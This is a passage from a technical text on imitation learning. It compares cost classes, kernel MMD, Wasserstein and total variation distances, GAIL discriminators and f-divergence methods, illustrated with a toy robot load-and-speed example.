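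Constants are the simplest case, with Φ = 1/(1 − γ) everywhere. Another case is any function of a variable that no action affects. A highway driver cannot change the weather, so a feature that equals 1 when it rains has the same average for every driver who starts from the same distribution of states. Comparing the learner with the expert on this feature gives no information about how to drive.

Call the set of all these functions U. It has one dimension for each state, because different choices of Φ give different functions u when γ is below 1. If the distance is zero, the policy matches the expert on every sum of a function in the span of C and a function in U. In a finite environment where the expert's occupancy measure is positive everywhere, a zero distance does not guarantee a match on any other function. Suppose g is not such a sum. By linear algebra, some table Δ has zero inner product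 with everything in C and U but not with g. For a small enough positive t, the table ρ_E + tΔ has no negative entries. It also satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy, which matches the expert on all of C but differs on g.

In the load-and-speed problem γ is 0, so U consists of the functions that depend on the load alone. Suppose "fast" is the only feature, and the designer adds a second one that equals 1 when the load is heavy. Every policy averages 1/2 on this feature, so the matching policies are still those with x + y = 1. Suppose the designer instead adds the product feature "heavy and fast". Its average is x/2, which is 0 for the expert, so a match requires x = 0. Since x + y = 1, y must be 1, and only the expert's policy matches. "Fast" and "heavy and fast" would also identify any other expert in this problem, because the table has four entries,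 U accounts for two dimensions, and the features supply the other two. Identifying every possible expert in an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions would take 3,000 functions that are independent of each other and of U.

Some experts are easier to identify because occupancy measures cannot be negative. Suppose C contains only the cost that equals 1 for the wrong speed and 0 for the right one, along with its negative. The average of this cost is (x + 1 − y)/2, which is 0 for the expert and positive for every other policy. This one function is therefore enough to identify the expert, even though together with U it spans only three of the four dimensions. The same is true of any cost in C for which the expert's occupancy measure is the only optimal one. But if the expert chooses the wrong speed one time in ten with either load, the average is 0.1, and a learner with x = 0.2 and y = 1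 has the same average. A well-chosen cost can therefore replace a rich class when the expert is exactly optimal for that cost, but human demonstrators rarely are exactly optimal.

### How the class weighs mismatches

Training usually stops at a small distance instead of zero. The question is then how far apart learner and expert can be on a function g that is not in C. Suppose that g = u + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ with u in U and each cᵢ in C. Then

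|⟨Δ, g⟩| ≤ Σᵢ |wᵢ| · d_C(ρ_π, ρ_E).

Zhang and colleagues allow only constants in place of u and call the smallest possible value of Σᵢ |wᵢ| the variation norm of g. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) gives a closely related bound in terms of the Minkowski functional, the factor by which one has to enlarge the class before it contains g.

The span determines whether this factor is finite, and the size and shape of the class determine how large it is. Take C to be "fast", "heavy and fast" and their negatives. The wrong-speed cost equals

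2 · "heavy and fast" − "fast" + "light",

where "light" belongs to U, so the factor is 2 + 1 = 3. If the distance is 0.01, the learner can choose the wrong speed in at most 3% of episodes, and the policy with x = 0.02 and y = 0.96 does so. Now multiply "heavy and fast" by 0.1 and leave the rest alone. The span is the same, and the expert is still the only policy at distance zero, but the factor rises to 2 · 10 + 1 = 21. A distance of 0.01 now permits errors in 21% of episodes, for example with x = 0.2 and y = 0.78. A designer who checks only whether the class identifies the expert would not notice the difference.

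If the true cost has factor K, the gap in return is at most K · d_C/(1 − γ). The gap can actually grow with the length of the task, as an example from Swamy and colleagues shows. The learner takes a wrong action in the first state with probability ε and then stays in a bad state until the end. Its average cost per step differs from the expert's by only ε, but its total cost over T steps is εT higher.

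Let C be absolutely convex, which means that it contains Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ whenever it contains each cᵢ and Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ 1. *Hierarchical Integral Probability Metrics* (2024) proves that the functions a·c + b, with c in C and any numbers a and b, are then exactly the linear span of C and the constants. Ignoring the size of the functions in C therefore leaves only their span, which is enough to determine whether the distance is zero. Chen and colleagues recall from Müller's paper that every distance also stays the same when a class is enlarged with convex combinations, constants, uniform limits and copies scaled by a factor between −1 and 1.

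When g is only a limit of functions in the span, the bound has another term. If a function of variation norm at most r can approximate g to within ε(r), the gap is at most 2ε(r) + r·d_C, and r can be chosen to minimise this bound. For single-neuron discriminators, the bound can be very weak even with the best r. Zhang and colleagues consider rectified neurons, which output max(v·z + b, 0), with the weights restricted to norm 1 and inputs in a unit ball of dimension D. They bound the gap for bounded Lipschitz functions by roughly d_C to the power 2/(D + 3). In ten dimensions, reducing d_C by a factor of 100 only about halves this bound. So although single-neuron discriminators identify the distribution in principle, a small distance under such a weak class may be poor evidence that behaviour is similar.

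### Linear costs, and costs with a known sign

The table compares several classes on the running example. The learner goes fast with probability 1/2 whatever the load, which is the policy that maximum entropy selected when "fast" was the only feature.

| Cost class | Distance from the x = y = 1/2 learner to the expert | Policies at distance zero from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast" and its negative | 0 | All with x + y = 1 |
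| "Heavy and fast" and its negative | 0.25 | All with x = 0 |
| Weighted sums of both features, ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | 0.25 | The expert only |
| Unit ball of a Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.32 | The expert only |
| Costs that change by at most 1 when the load or the speed changes | 0.5 | The expert only |
| All costs whose values span a range of at most 1 | 0.5 | The expert only |

For weighted sums of k features with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the distance is the feature gap ‖μ_π − μ_E‖. When this gap is not zero, the result depends on the features' units. If one feature is following distance, recording it in metres instead of kilometres multiplies its gap by 1,000, and the learner will match the other features less accurately to reduce it. The policies that match every feature exactly are the same in either unit.

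Syed and Schapire, and later Syed and colleagues, used a class that is not closed under negation. They took the basis costs f₁, …, f_k with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so the class is the convex hull of the basis costs. A linear function on a convex hull is largest at one of the corners, and Ho and Ermon write the learner's objective accordingly as

maxᵢ ( E_{ρ_π}[fᵢ] − E_{ρ_E}[fᵢ] ),

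the worst excess over any single basis cost. There is no absolute value, so this is not an IPM. The learner pays nothing for having a lower cost than the expert. Copying the expert gives a value of 0, so the minimum is at most 0, and a policy that reaches 0 or less is no worse than the expert on every cost in the class. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, make the same point about reward classes in general: without further conditions, the largest difference in return is not a metric.

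This one-sidedness is useful when the expert makes mistakes and the designer knows the sign each cost should have. Suppose the basis costs are "heavy and fast", which is dangerous, and "slow", which wastes time. If the expert goes fast with one heavy load in five and slow with one light load in five, then x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, and the expert's average costs are 0.1 and 0.5. The policy that minimizes the largest excess over the expert's averages has x = 0.1 and y = 1. Its averages are 0.05 and 0.45, both lower than the expert's. If the class also contained the negatives of these costs, the learner would reproduce the expert's mistakes.

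But leaving out a cost does more harm than in the symmetric case. If "slow" is the only basis cost, the learner minimizes it by always going fast, even with heavy loads. Matching the average of "slow" in both directions would at least keep the overall share of fast episodes at 1/2. The one-sided method therefore depends more on the designer's list of costs, since the demonstrations supply only an upper limit on each cost.

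Kim and Park write the general aim of apprenticeship learning as J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for all c in C, where J_c is the expected total cost. If C contains −c as well as c, the two inequalities together give equality, so the learner must match the expert's expected total cost under c. The same holds if C contains −c + u instead, for some function u in U. For example, if "slow" and "fast" are both basis costs, the learner has to match the share of fast episodes, because the two costs add up to 1 and constants match automatically.

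### Kernel classes

To go beyond a fixed list of features, Kim and Park let the costs range over the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where the kernel function k(z, ·) serves as the feature vector of a state-action pair z. The feature expectation of a policy is then a function as well, Σ_z ρ_π(z) k(z, ·). The calculation for linear costs carries over without change, and the largest difference in cost is the length of the gap between the two feature expectations. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

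MMD² = Σ_{z,z′} Δ(z) k(z, z′) Δ(z′).

The cost that attains the maximum is also explicit. Up to scale it is

c*(z) = Σ_{z′} ρ_π(z′) k(z′, z) − Σ_{z′} ρ_E(z′) k(z′, z),

which is high near pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert and low near pairs it visits less often. Kim and Park estimate c* by averaging over samples and use it directly as the cost for the next policy update, so they do not need to train a discriminator.

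The kernel determines which statistics must match when the distance is zero. With the linear kernel φ(z)·φ(z′), only the feature averages must match, as in ordinary feature matching. With the polynomial kernel (φ(z)·φ(z′) + 1)^d, all moments of the features up to order d must match, including averages of products. In the load problem, suppose φ consists of "heavy" and "fast". With d = 1, the learner that ignores the load is at distance zero from the expert. With d = 2, the average of the product "heavy and fast" must also match, so only the expert is at distance zero. In a continuous space, however, different distributions can have the same moments up to any given order.

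*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) calls a kernel characteristic if the MMD is zero only for equal distributions. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ) is a standard example. When there are finitely many pairs, a kernel is characteristic if the double sum for MMD² is positive for every non-zero Δ whose entries sum to 0. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) shows how to construct a counterexample when this condition fails. The construction takes such a Δ for which the double sum is zero, splits it into its positive and negative entries, and rescales each part into a probability distribution. The two distributions differ, but the MMD between them is zero.

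A characteristic kernel separates all distributions, including those that are not occupancy measures of any policy, so imitation can succeed with a kernel that is not characteristic. For example, the linear kernel on the features "fast" and "heavy and fast" cannot separate a robot that receives only heavy loads from one that receives only light loads if both always go slow, because both features are zero for every slow load. But half of the loads are heavy under every policy, so no policy produces either of these distributions, and the kernel still identifies the expert.

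Gaussian kernels of different widths σ show that two classes of cost functions can agree on which learners are at distance zero from the expert but differ greatly in the distances they give to other learners. If the load and the speed are coded as 0 or 1 and q = exp(−1/σ), the learner with x = y = 1/2 is at distance (1 − q)/2 from the expert, and a learner that always goes fast is at distance √((1 − q)/2). With σ = 1 these distances are 0.32 and 0.56. With σ = 100 they are 0.005 and 0.071, so the second learner is about 14 times as far from the expert as the first, although both choose the wrong speed in half of all episodes. A wide kernel is nearly linear over the range of the data, so it gives much more weight to a wrong average speed than to a wrong relation between speed and load. With σ = 100, a learner could easily stop training, or accept some extra randomness, before it had learned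 to take the load into account.

Kim and Park added two Gaussian kernels of different widths to cover several ranges of distance between data points. They set one σ to the median squared distance between data points from the expert and the initial policy together, and the other to the median between the expert's data points only. These heuristics fit σ to the scale of the data, but the task's costs may vary on a different scale.

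### Lipschitz and bounded costs

A cost function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two state-action pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs. The IPM over all such functions is the Wasserstein-1 distance. By a classical duality theorem, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* reviews, this also equals the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

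In the load problem, suppose that changing the load costs 1 and changing the speed costs 1. The learner with x = y = 1/2 puts 1/4 too much probability on each of "heavy and fast" and "light and slow", and 1/4 too little on each of the other two pairs. Moving the excess to the correct speed for each load costs 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. No plan costs less, because the wrong-speed cost is 1-Lipschitz and its expected value differs by 0.5 between the learner and the expert.

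The answer depends on the choice of distance between pairs. Suppose that pairs differing only in load are 0.1 apart. The shortest way to move the surplus is now from "heavy and fast" to "light and fast", and from "light and slow" to "heavy and slow", which puts the same learner at a distance of 0.05 from the expert. The expert is still the only policy at distance zero. The wrong-speed cost changes by 1 over a distance of 0.1, so it must be divided by 10 to belong to the class. The bound on its gap is therefore 10 · 0.05 = 0.5, which equals the true gap.

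In a finite environment, every function becomes 1-Lipschitz after division by a large enough number, so the span of the Lipschitz class contains all functions. In continuous spaces, the Lipschitz class also separates all distributions for which the distance is defined. The Lipschitz restriction itself does not help separate distributions, because it makes the class smaller, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper. They attribute its benefits to more stable training and better generalization from samples. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) describes the same tension between limiting how irregular the test functions can be and keeping enough of them to tell distributions apart.

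Allowing every cost whose values differ by at most 1 gives the total variation distance. The best cost is 1 where the learner has more probability than the expert and 0 elsewhere, so the distance is half the sum of the absolute values of Δ. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the learner and expert assign to any set of state-action pairs. For the learner with x = y = 1/2, it is 4 · (1/4)/2 = 0.5. Some works, including *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020), use functions with values between −1 and 1, which doubles the result to 1. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) cites Müller for the result that the functions whose values differ by at most 1 are the largest class that produces the total variation distance.

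On the four pairs of the load problem, the Wasserstein-1 and total variation distances agree for this learner, but in continuous spaces they can differ widely. Suppose an expert always drives at 100 km/h and a learner always drives at 100.1 km/h. With distance measured in km/h, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the learner drove at 30 km/h. The total variation distance therefore doesn't indicate whether a learner is getting closer to the expert until their distributions overlap.

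The Wasserstein distance has this sensitivity because its class contains only costs that change gradually. A fine for every speed above 100 km/h is outside this class, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. The expert in the example never pays the fine and the learner pays it at every step, although the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is only 0.1. The class for total variation includes this fine. The choice between the two classes should depend on whether the true cost is likely to have such jumps where the learner's small errors matter.

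Richer classes also make the distance harder to estimate from a sample, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a learner trained on finitely many demonstrations, and this guarantee weakens as the reward class grows. GAIL compares occupancy measures with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is an f-divergence. No class C produces that divergence as its IPM, because total variation is the only non-trivial f-divergence that is also an IPM, according to *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009).

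## Classifier discriminators and divergences between occupancy measures

GAIL replaces the fixed class of costs with a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. If the classifier can represent any function, its best achievable loss gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. But real classifiers are limited. A logistic classifier on a fixed set of features fails to separate the learner from the expert if and only if their feature expectations agree, so a limited discriminator like this one leads back to feature matching.

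### A penalty that depends on the expert

Ho and Ermon set the penalty on a cost function c to

ψ_GA(c) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s, a) g(c(s, a)), with g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ),

if c is negative at every state-action pair, and to +∞ otherwise. Any negative cost function is therefore available, including one that treats every pair differently. A fixed class, such as the weighted sums of k features, excludes almost all of these functions whatever the demonstrations look like.

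The function g has its minimum, about 1.39, at a cost of −log 2 ≈ −0.69. It rises to 4.6 at a cost of −0.01 and to 5.0 at a cost of −5. Ho and Ermon stress the rise near zero, which heavily penalizes cost functions that assign high costs to the expert's behaviour. The rise as the cost becomes very negative is also needed, because without it the objective could grow without limit as the cost fell on pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner. Because ρ_E weights the penalty, pairs that the expert never visits add nothing to it, and their costs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

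### From a classifier's loss to the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The formula for g comes from the logistic loss. A classifier gives each pair a score t, and D = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the probability it assigns to the pair having come from the learner. The logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) equals −log D. The classifier incurs ℓ(t) on a learner's pair and ℓ(−t) = −log(1 − D) on an expert's pair, so its lowest possible total loss, with the sign reversed, is

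max_D Σ_{s,a} [ ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D) ].

Now let c = log D, which can be any negative number. Each term of the sum becomes ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ), which is the same as

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E [ −c − log(1 − eᶜ) ].

The bracket is g(c). The maximum is therefore ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E), the distance that the penalty ψ_GA induces between occupancy measures.

With no restriction on D, one can maximize at each pair separately. Setting the derivative ρ_π/D − ρ_E/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator

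D*(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

Let m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2 be the midpoint of the two occupancy measures. Substituting D* into the objective gives

KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m) − 2 log 2,

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The two KL terms together are the Jensen-Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it. Most authors put a factor of 1/2 in front. The constant −2 log 2 is what a classifier gets by guessing with D = 1/2 everywhere, so the divergence measures how much the best classifier gains over guessing. It is zero only if ρ_π = ρ_E.

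In the load-and-speed problem, consider again the learner that goes fast with probability 1/2 whatever the load. It puts 1/4 on each of the four pairs, while the expert puts 1/2 on "heavy and slow" and 1/2 on "light and fast". On the expert's two pairs D* = (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. On the other two D* = 1, a value the classifier can approach but not reach. The midpoint m is 3/8 on the expert's pairs and 1/8 on the others, so

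KL(ρ_π ‖ m) = ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2 ≈ 0.144, KL(ρ_E ‖ m) = log(4/3) ≈ 0.288.

The divergence is 0.432 nats under Ho and Ermon's definition, or 0.216 if the factor 1/2 is included. For a learner that always goes fast, it is 0.693 nats under their definition, although the total variation distance is the same for both learners.

GAIL minimizes this divergence minus λ times the policy's entropy. In general, it matches the expert exactly only if λ = 0, although Ho and Ermon write that the method "can imitate expert policies exactly". In the example, suppose the learner chooses the wrong speed with probability e for either load. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives log((2 − e)/(1 − e)) = λ log((1 − e)/e). The learner errs in 29% of episodes with λ = 1 and in about 0.1% with λ = 0.1.

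### The alternating algorithm

GAIL represents both the policy and D by neural networks and searches for a saddle point of the classifier objective minus the entropy bonus. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights to increase the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's.
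3. Treat log D as a cost, estimate the discounted cost that follows each visited pair, and change the policy to reduce it, with an extra term for entropy if λ > 0.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the sampled states. They say this is needed because the gradient estimate is noisy. The method also needs small steps because the cost is correct only near the current policy. When D is optimal, small changes in D have no first-order effect on the objective, so we can treat D as fixed when computing the policy gradient. This no longer holds after a large policy change.

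For example, suppose the expert chooses the wrong speed 10% of the time and the learner 20%. The optimal discriminator then gives a cost of log(0.8/1.7) ≈ −0.75 to the right speed and log(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.41 to the wrong one. A small step to reduce this cost correctly makes errors rarer. Minimizing it completely would eliminate errors, taking the learner's error rate below the expert's 10%, and the next discriminator would have to raise it again. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm fully optimized each reward, which is why it had to return a mixture of policies.

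### Other losses and other divergences

An f-divergence has the form D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q f(p/q), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Ho and Ermon show how to obtain more of these by changing the classifier's loss. Take any strictly decreasing convex loss ℓ and use the cost c = −ℓ(t), so that t = ℓ⁻¹(−c). The same rearrangement as before yields the penalty

ψ_ℓ(c) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E g_ℓ(c), with g_ℓ(x) = −x + ℓ(−ℓ⁻¹(−x)),

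and ψ*_ℓ(ρ_π − ρ_E) is minus the lowest expected loss of any classifier. As a function of the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E, this is a maximum of linear functions at each pair and therefore convex, which makes it an f-divergence up to a constant. The exponential loss e^(−t), for instance, has g_ℓ(x) = −x − 1/x. Its lowest expected loss is 2 Σ √(ρ_π ρ_E), so the learner minimizes the squared Hellinger distance Σ (√ρ_π − √ρ_E)².

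The construction charges ℓ(t) on one side and ℓ(−t) on the other. Exchanging learner and expert only reverses the sign of the scores, so it can produce only symmetric divergences, which leaves out both directions of the KL divergence. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, remove this limit with the penalty

ψ_f(c) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E [ f*(c) − c ],

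where f* is the convex conjugate of f. The term −c again cancels against −ρ_E c, leaving the supremum of Σ [ρ_π c − ρ_E f*(c)], which is D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E). The penalty ψ_GA is the case f*(c) = −log(1 − eᶜ).

Their algorithm, f-MAX, uses the divergence in the opposite order, D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π). This loses no generality, since replacing f(x) by x f(1/x) exchanges the arguments. f-MAX trains a function T to maximize E_{ρ_E}[T] − E_{ρ_π}[f*(T)], then trains the policy with f*(T) as its reward. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, arrive at essentially the same scheme, f-VIM, and add an output function that keeps T in the range where f* is finite. They aim to match whole trajectories, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length, so they compare average state-action distributions instead. They prove that the divergence between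 these distributions is a lower bound on the divergence between trajectory distributions.

Let κ denote the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π at a pair. The best T is f′(κ), so each of these methods in effect uses a reward that depends on κ. The table applies them to the expert who errs 10% of the time and the learner who errs 20%. There, κ is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for the right speed and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the wrong one.

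| Method, with an optimal discriminator | Reward | Right speed | Wrong speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, as Ho and Ermon define it | log(1 + κ) | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GAIL, as Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it | −log(1 + 1/κ) | −0.64 | −1.10 |
| f-MAX for KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), without a constant | log κ | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| f-VIM for KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) | κ | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| FAIRL | −κ log κ | −0.13 | 0.35 |

The two GAIL rewards differ by more than a reversal of labels. Ghasemipour and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, whereas Ho and Ermon use minus the logarithm of the probability that it came from the learner. Small policy steps that increase Ho and Ermon's reward reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Small steps that increase the other reward reduce 2·KL(m ‖ ρ_E), which is infinite if the learner ever visits a pair that the expert never visits.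 Ghasemipour and colleagues' statement that GAIL's reward only discourages behaviour applies to their version but not to Ho and Ermon's, which is never negative.

For f(κ) = −log κ, f-MAX minimizes the "reverse" KL divergence KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E). Its reward is log κ, which is also the reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu and colleagues, 2018) if the discriminator is optimal. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that AIRL minimizes the reverse KL divergence. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *f-IRL*. They classify AIRL as an approximation to the forward KL divergence between trajectories, with biased importance weights, and treat the f-MAX algorithm for reverse KL as a variant of AIRL that learns only a policy. The rewards do match, but for an idealized discriminator rather than AIRL's specially structured one.

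Ghasemipour and colleagues' argument that f-MAX cannot minimize the "forward" KL divergence, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π), is less convincing. They argue that the policy's expected reward is Σ ρ_π · (ρ_E/ρ_π) = 1 for every policy, which leaves no training signal. But this calculation lets the reward change with the policy, whereas during a policy step the reward stays fixed at the κ of the current policy. In the table, this fixed reward favours the right speed. The resulting gradient is exactly that of the forward KL divergence, and f-VIM uses this reward.

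Ghasemipour and colleagues propose FAIRL as a replacement. Its expected reward Σ ρ_π · (−κ log κ) equals −KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π), but the gradient with the reward held fixed differs from the gradient of this quantity. In the table, FAIRL gives the wrong speed the higher reward, so a small policy step would move the learner further from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the reward severely penalizes pairs where the expert has more mass than the policy, and they interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. FAIRL nevertheless performed well in their experiments. Its success must depend on something the idealized analysis leaves out, perhaps large policy updates or the clipping and gradient penalty they applied to the discriminator.

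### A logistic classifier matches feature expectations

These calculations assume that D can take any value at any state-action pair. With finitely many demonstrations in a large environment, such a classifier would memorize them and set D close to 1 on every pair missing from the sample. GAIL would then have the same problem as exact matching. Practical discriminators therefore generalize from given or learned features.

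Suppose that D = σ(w·φ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), φ is a given feature vector and w contains the weights to be learned. The classifier's objective is

V(w) = Σ_{s,a} [ ρ_π log σ(w·φ) + ρ_E log σ(−w·φ) ].

Since log σ is concave and w·φ is linear in w, V is concave. Its gradient is

∇V(w) = Σ_{s,a} [ ρ_π (1 − D) φ − ρ_E D φ ].

At w = 0, the classifier outputs D = 1/2 everywhere, which amounts to guessing, and the gradient of V is (μ_π − μ_E)/2, half the difference in feature expectations. If the feature expectations are equal, the gradient is zero, and because V is concave, w = 0 is a global maximum, so no weights do better than guessing. If they differ, a small enough step in the direction μ_π − μ_E does better. The classifier therefore fails to separate learner from expert exactly when μ_π = μ_E. Adding an intercept does not change this, because both distributions sum to 1.

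The policy step also resembles feature matching. For small w, the cost log σ(w·φ) is approximately −log 2 + w·φ/2, which is linear in the features. Starting from w = 0, a discriminator step raises the cost of features that the learner shows more often than the expert, as dual ascent does in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

A near-match on the classifier's objective also implies a near-match on features. Let G be the most that the classifier can gain over guessing, and let R be the greatest length of φ. The second derivative of log σ is never below −1/4, so

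V(w) + 2 log 2 ≥ ½ w·(μ_π − μ_E) − ¼ R²‖w‖².

Choosing w = (μ_π − μ_E)/R² gives G ≥ ‖μ_π − μ_E‖²/(4R²), or ‖μ_π − μ_E‖ ≤ 2R√G. A gain of 0.0001 limits the feature gap to 0.02R. Because of the square root, the gap can still be noticeable when the discriminator is barely better than guessing.

No such bound holds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A classifier whose only feature is "fast" gains 0 against the coin-tossing learner, while the unrestricted classifier gains 0.432. The restricted classifier also gains 0 against the policy that always chooses the wrong speed, even though that policy's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386, the largest possible. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere is therefore evidence that the features match, but it is evidence of a small divergence only if the features are rich enough.

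Even features that identify the expert may understate the divergence. If φ contains "fast" and "heavy and fast", only the expert's policy makes the gain zero, but the gain against the coin-tossing learner is 0.216 instead of 0.432, because the classifier has to give "heavy and slow" and "light and slow" the same score. Adding the feature "heavy" and an intercept does not change which policies match, but it lets the classifier score all four pairs separately and reach 0.432.

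In *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017) prove a corresponding result for generative adversarial networks. If the function T in the f-divergence objective is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, then for any f, the distributions that minimize the objective are exactly those whose feature expectations match the target distribution's. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, T is the logarithm of a probability. In a standard classifier, the score is linear in the features, not the log probability, so the concavity argument for V is needed in addition to their theorem.

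Liu and colleagues extend the result to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear function of learned features. Their version assumes that f* is finite everywhere, which excludes GAIL's f*, but the logistic argument extends in the same way. Ho and Ermon's discriminators have two hidden layers of 100 units, so for any fixed weights in those layers the output is a logistic classifier on 100 features. Discriminators of this kind all fail to beat guessing if and only if all 100 feature averages agree between the two distributions for every setting of the earlier weights. With unlimited weights, this condition forces the distributions to be equal on a compact space, by the argument about spans of neurons. But training never covers every setting. *Learning Implicit Generative Models with the Method of Learned Moments* (2018) points out that adversarial training matches at most one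 moment per generator step. Likewise, each policy step in GAIL uses a single function, the current log D.

Restricting the classifier can also help training. For the learner that drives at 100.1 km/h instead of the expert's 100, an unrestricted discriminator is as uninformative as the total variation distance. A logistic classifier on speed assigns a cost that rises smoothly with speed, so the learner can lower its cost by slowing down.

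### When no policy can match exactly

If a policy in the policy class has the expert's occupancy measure, it minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence and both KL divergences. The choice of divergence then affects only how training and estimation proceed. If the class contains no such policy, the choice also affects which policy is optimal.

For a discriminator with limited features, Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, characterize what the learner minimizes. If T can be any weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the objective equals

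min over p′ with E_{p′}[φ] = μ_E of D_f(p′ ‖ ρ_π),

where a minimum exists (in general it is an infimum). It measures the distance from the learner to the nearest distribution with the expert's feature expectations, and p′ need not be the occupancy measure of any policy. Suppose a learner goes fast with probability 0.8 whatever the load, and the only feature is "fast". Under the forward KL divergence, the nearest such distribution is the coin-tossing learner's. The objective is then 0.223, while KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) is 0.916. The difference, log 2, is the part due to ignoring the load.

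If the weights have length at most B, a penalty of B‖μ_E − E_{p′}[φ]‖ replaces the condition on p′ and is added to D_f(p′ ‖ ρ_π) before minimizing over p′. Liu and Chaudhuri describe the KL case as a combination of maximum likelihood and the method of moments. The features determine what has to match, but f still affects the trade-off between features that the learner cannot match together.

The best-known difference between the divergences appears when experts have several distinct ways of doing a task, called modes. In an example by Ke and colleagues, demonstrators steer left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, but the policy can represent only a bell curve of fixed width around one steering angle. Forward KL is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to something the expert does, so minimizing it favours policies that cover both modes, even if they also give probability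 to steering into the obstacle. Reverse KL is infinite if the learner does something the expert never does, but it is only log 2 if the learner reproduces one of two equal modes and ignores the other, so minimizing it favours picking one side.

Ke and colleagues reduce this to a problem with one state and three actions. The expert takes a or b with probability 1/2 each and never takes c. The learner can always take a, always take b, or use a mixed policy that takes a and b with probability ε each and c with probability 1 − 2ε. For ε strictly between 0 and 1/2:

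| Divergence from the expert | Always a | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | log(1/(2ε)) |
| Reverse KL | 0.693 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, ε = 0.2 | 0.432 | 0.549 |
| Jensen-Shannon, ε = 0.3 | 0.432 | 0.328 |

The policy that minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence switches from covering one mode to covering both at ε = 1/4. At ε = 0.3 the mixed policy has the lowest divergence, although it takes c in 40% of episodes. If c means hitting the obstacle, this is the wrong choice, and Ke and colleagues are right to recommend reverse KL for such tasks. Their argument assumes that either mode is acceptable by itself. A learner that must reproduce the variety of the demonstrations, for example to simulate human traffic, should not drop either mode.

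Reverse KL can pick a single mode only if the policy class contains a policy that stays within it. Suppose the robot in the load-and-speed problem cannot observe the load, so it goes fast with the same probability p in both cases, and the expert errs 10% of the time. Then KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) is a constant minus the entropy of the robot's choice of speed, so it is minimized at p = 1/2. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon are minimized at the same p. Always going slow would be correct for heavy loads but wrong for light ones, and the robot cannot choose which load it gets. The expert appears to have two modes of behaviour because its speed depends on the load, and this policy class cannot express that dependence, whichever divergence is used.

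Reverse KL is also hard to estimate. Its optimal T is −ρ_π/ρ_E, which has a very large magnitude where the learner often does something that the expert rarely does. Ke and colleagues warn that learning such a function may take exponentially many samples. They also say that no finite sample can establish a useful upper bound, because it cannot rule out that the expert never takes some action the learner takes. A trained discriminator provides a lower bound, apart from sampling error, and the policy is trained to minimize that bound. The true divergence may therefore remain large if the discriminator misses differences between the learner and the expert.

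## Behaviour that state-action statistics do not determine

Suppose that the discriminator can represent any function of state and action, and that training succeeds completely, so that ρ_π equals ρ_E at every state-action pair. If the expert's action probabilities depend only on the current state, the learner then acts as the expert does in every state that either of them visits. The probability of a trajectory is the product

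p₀(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

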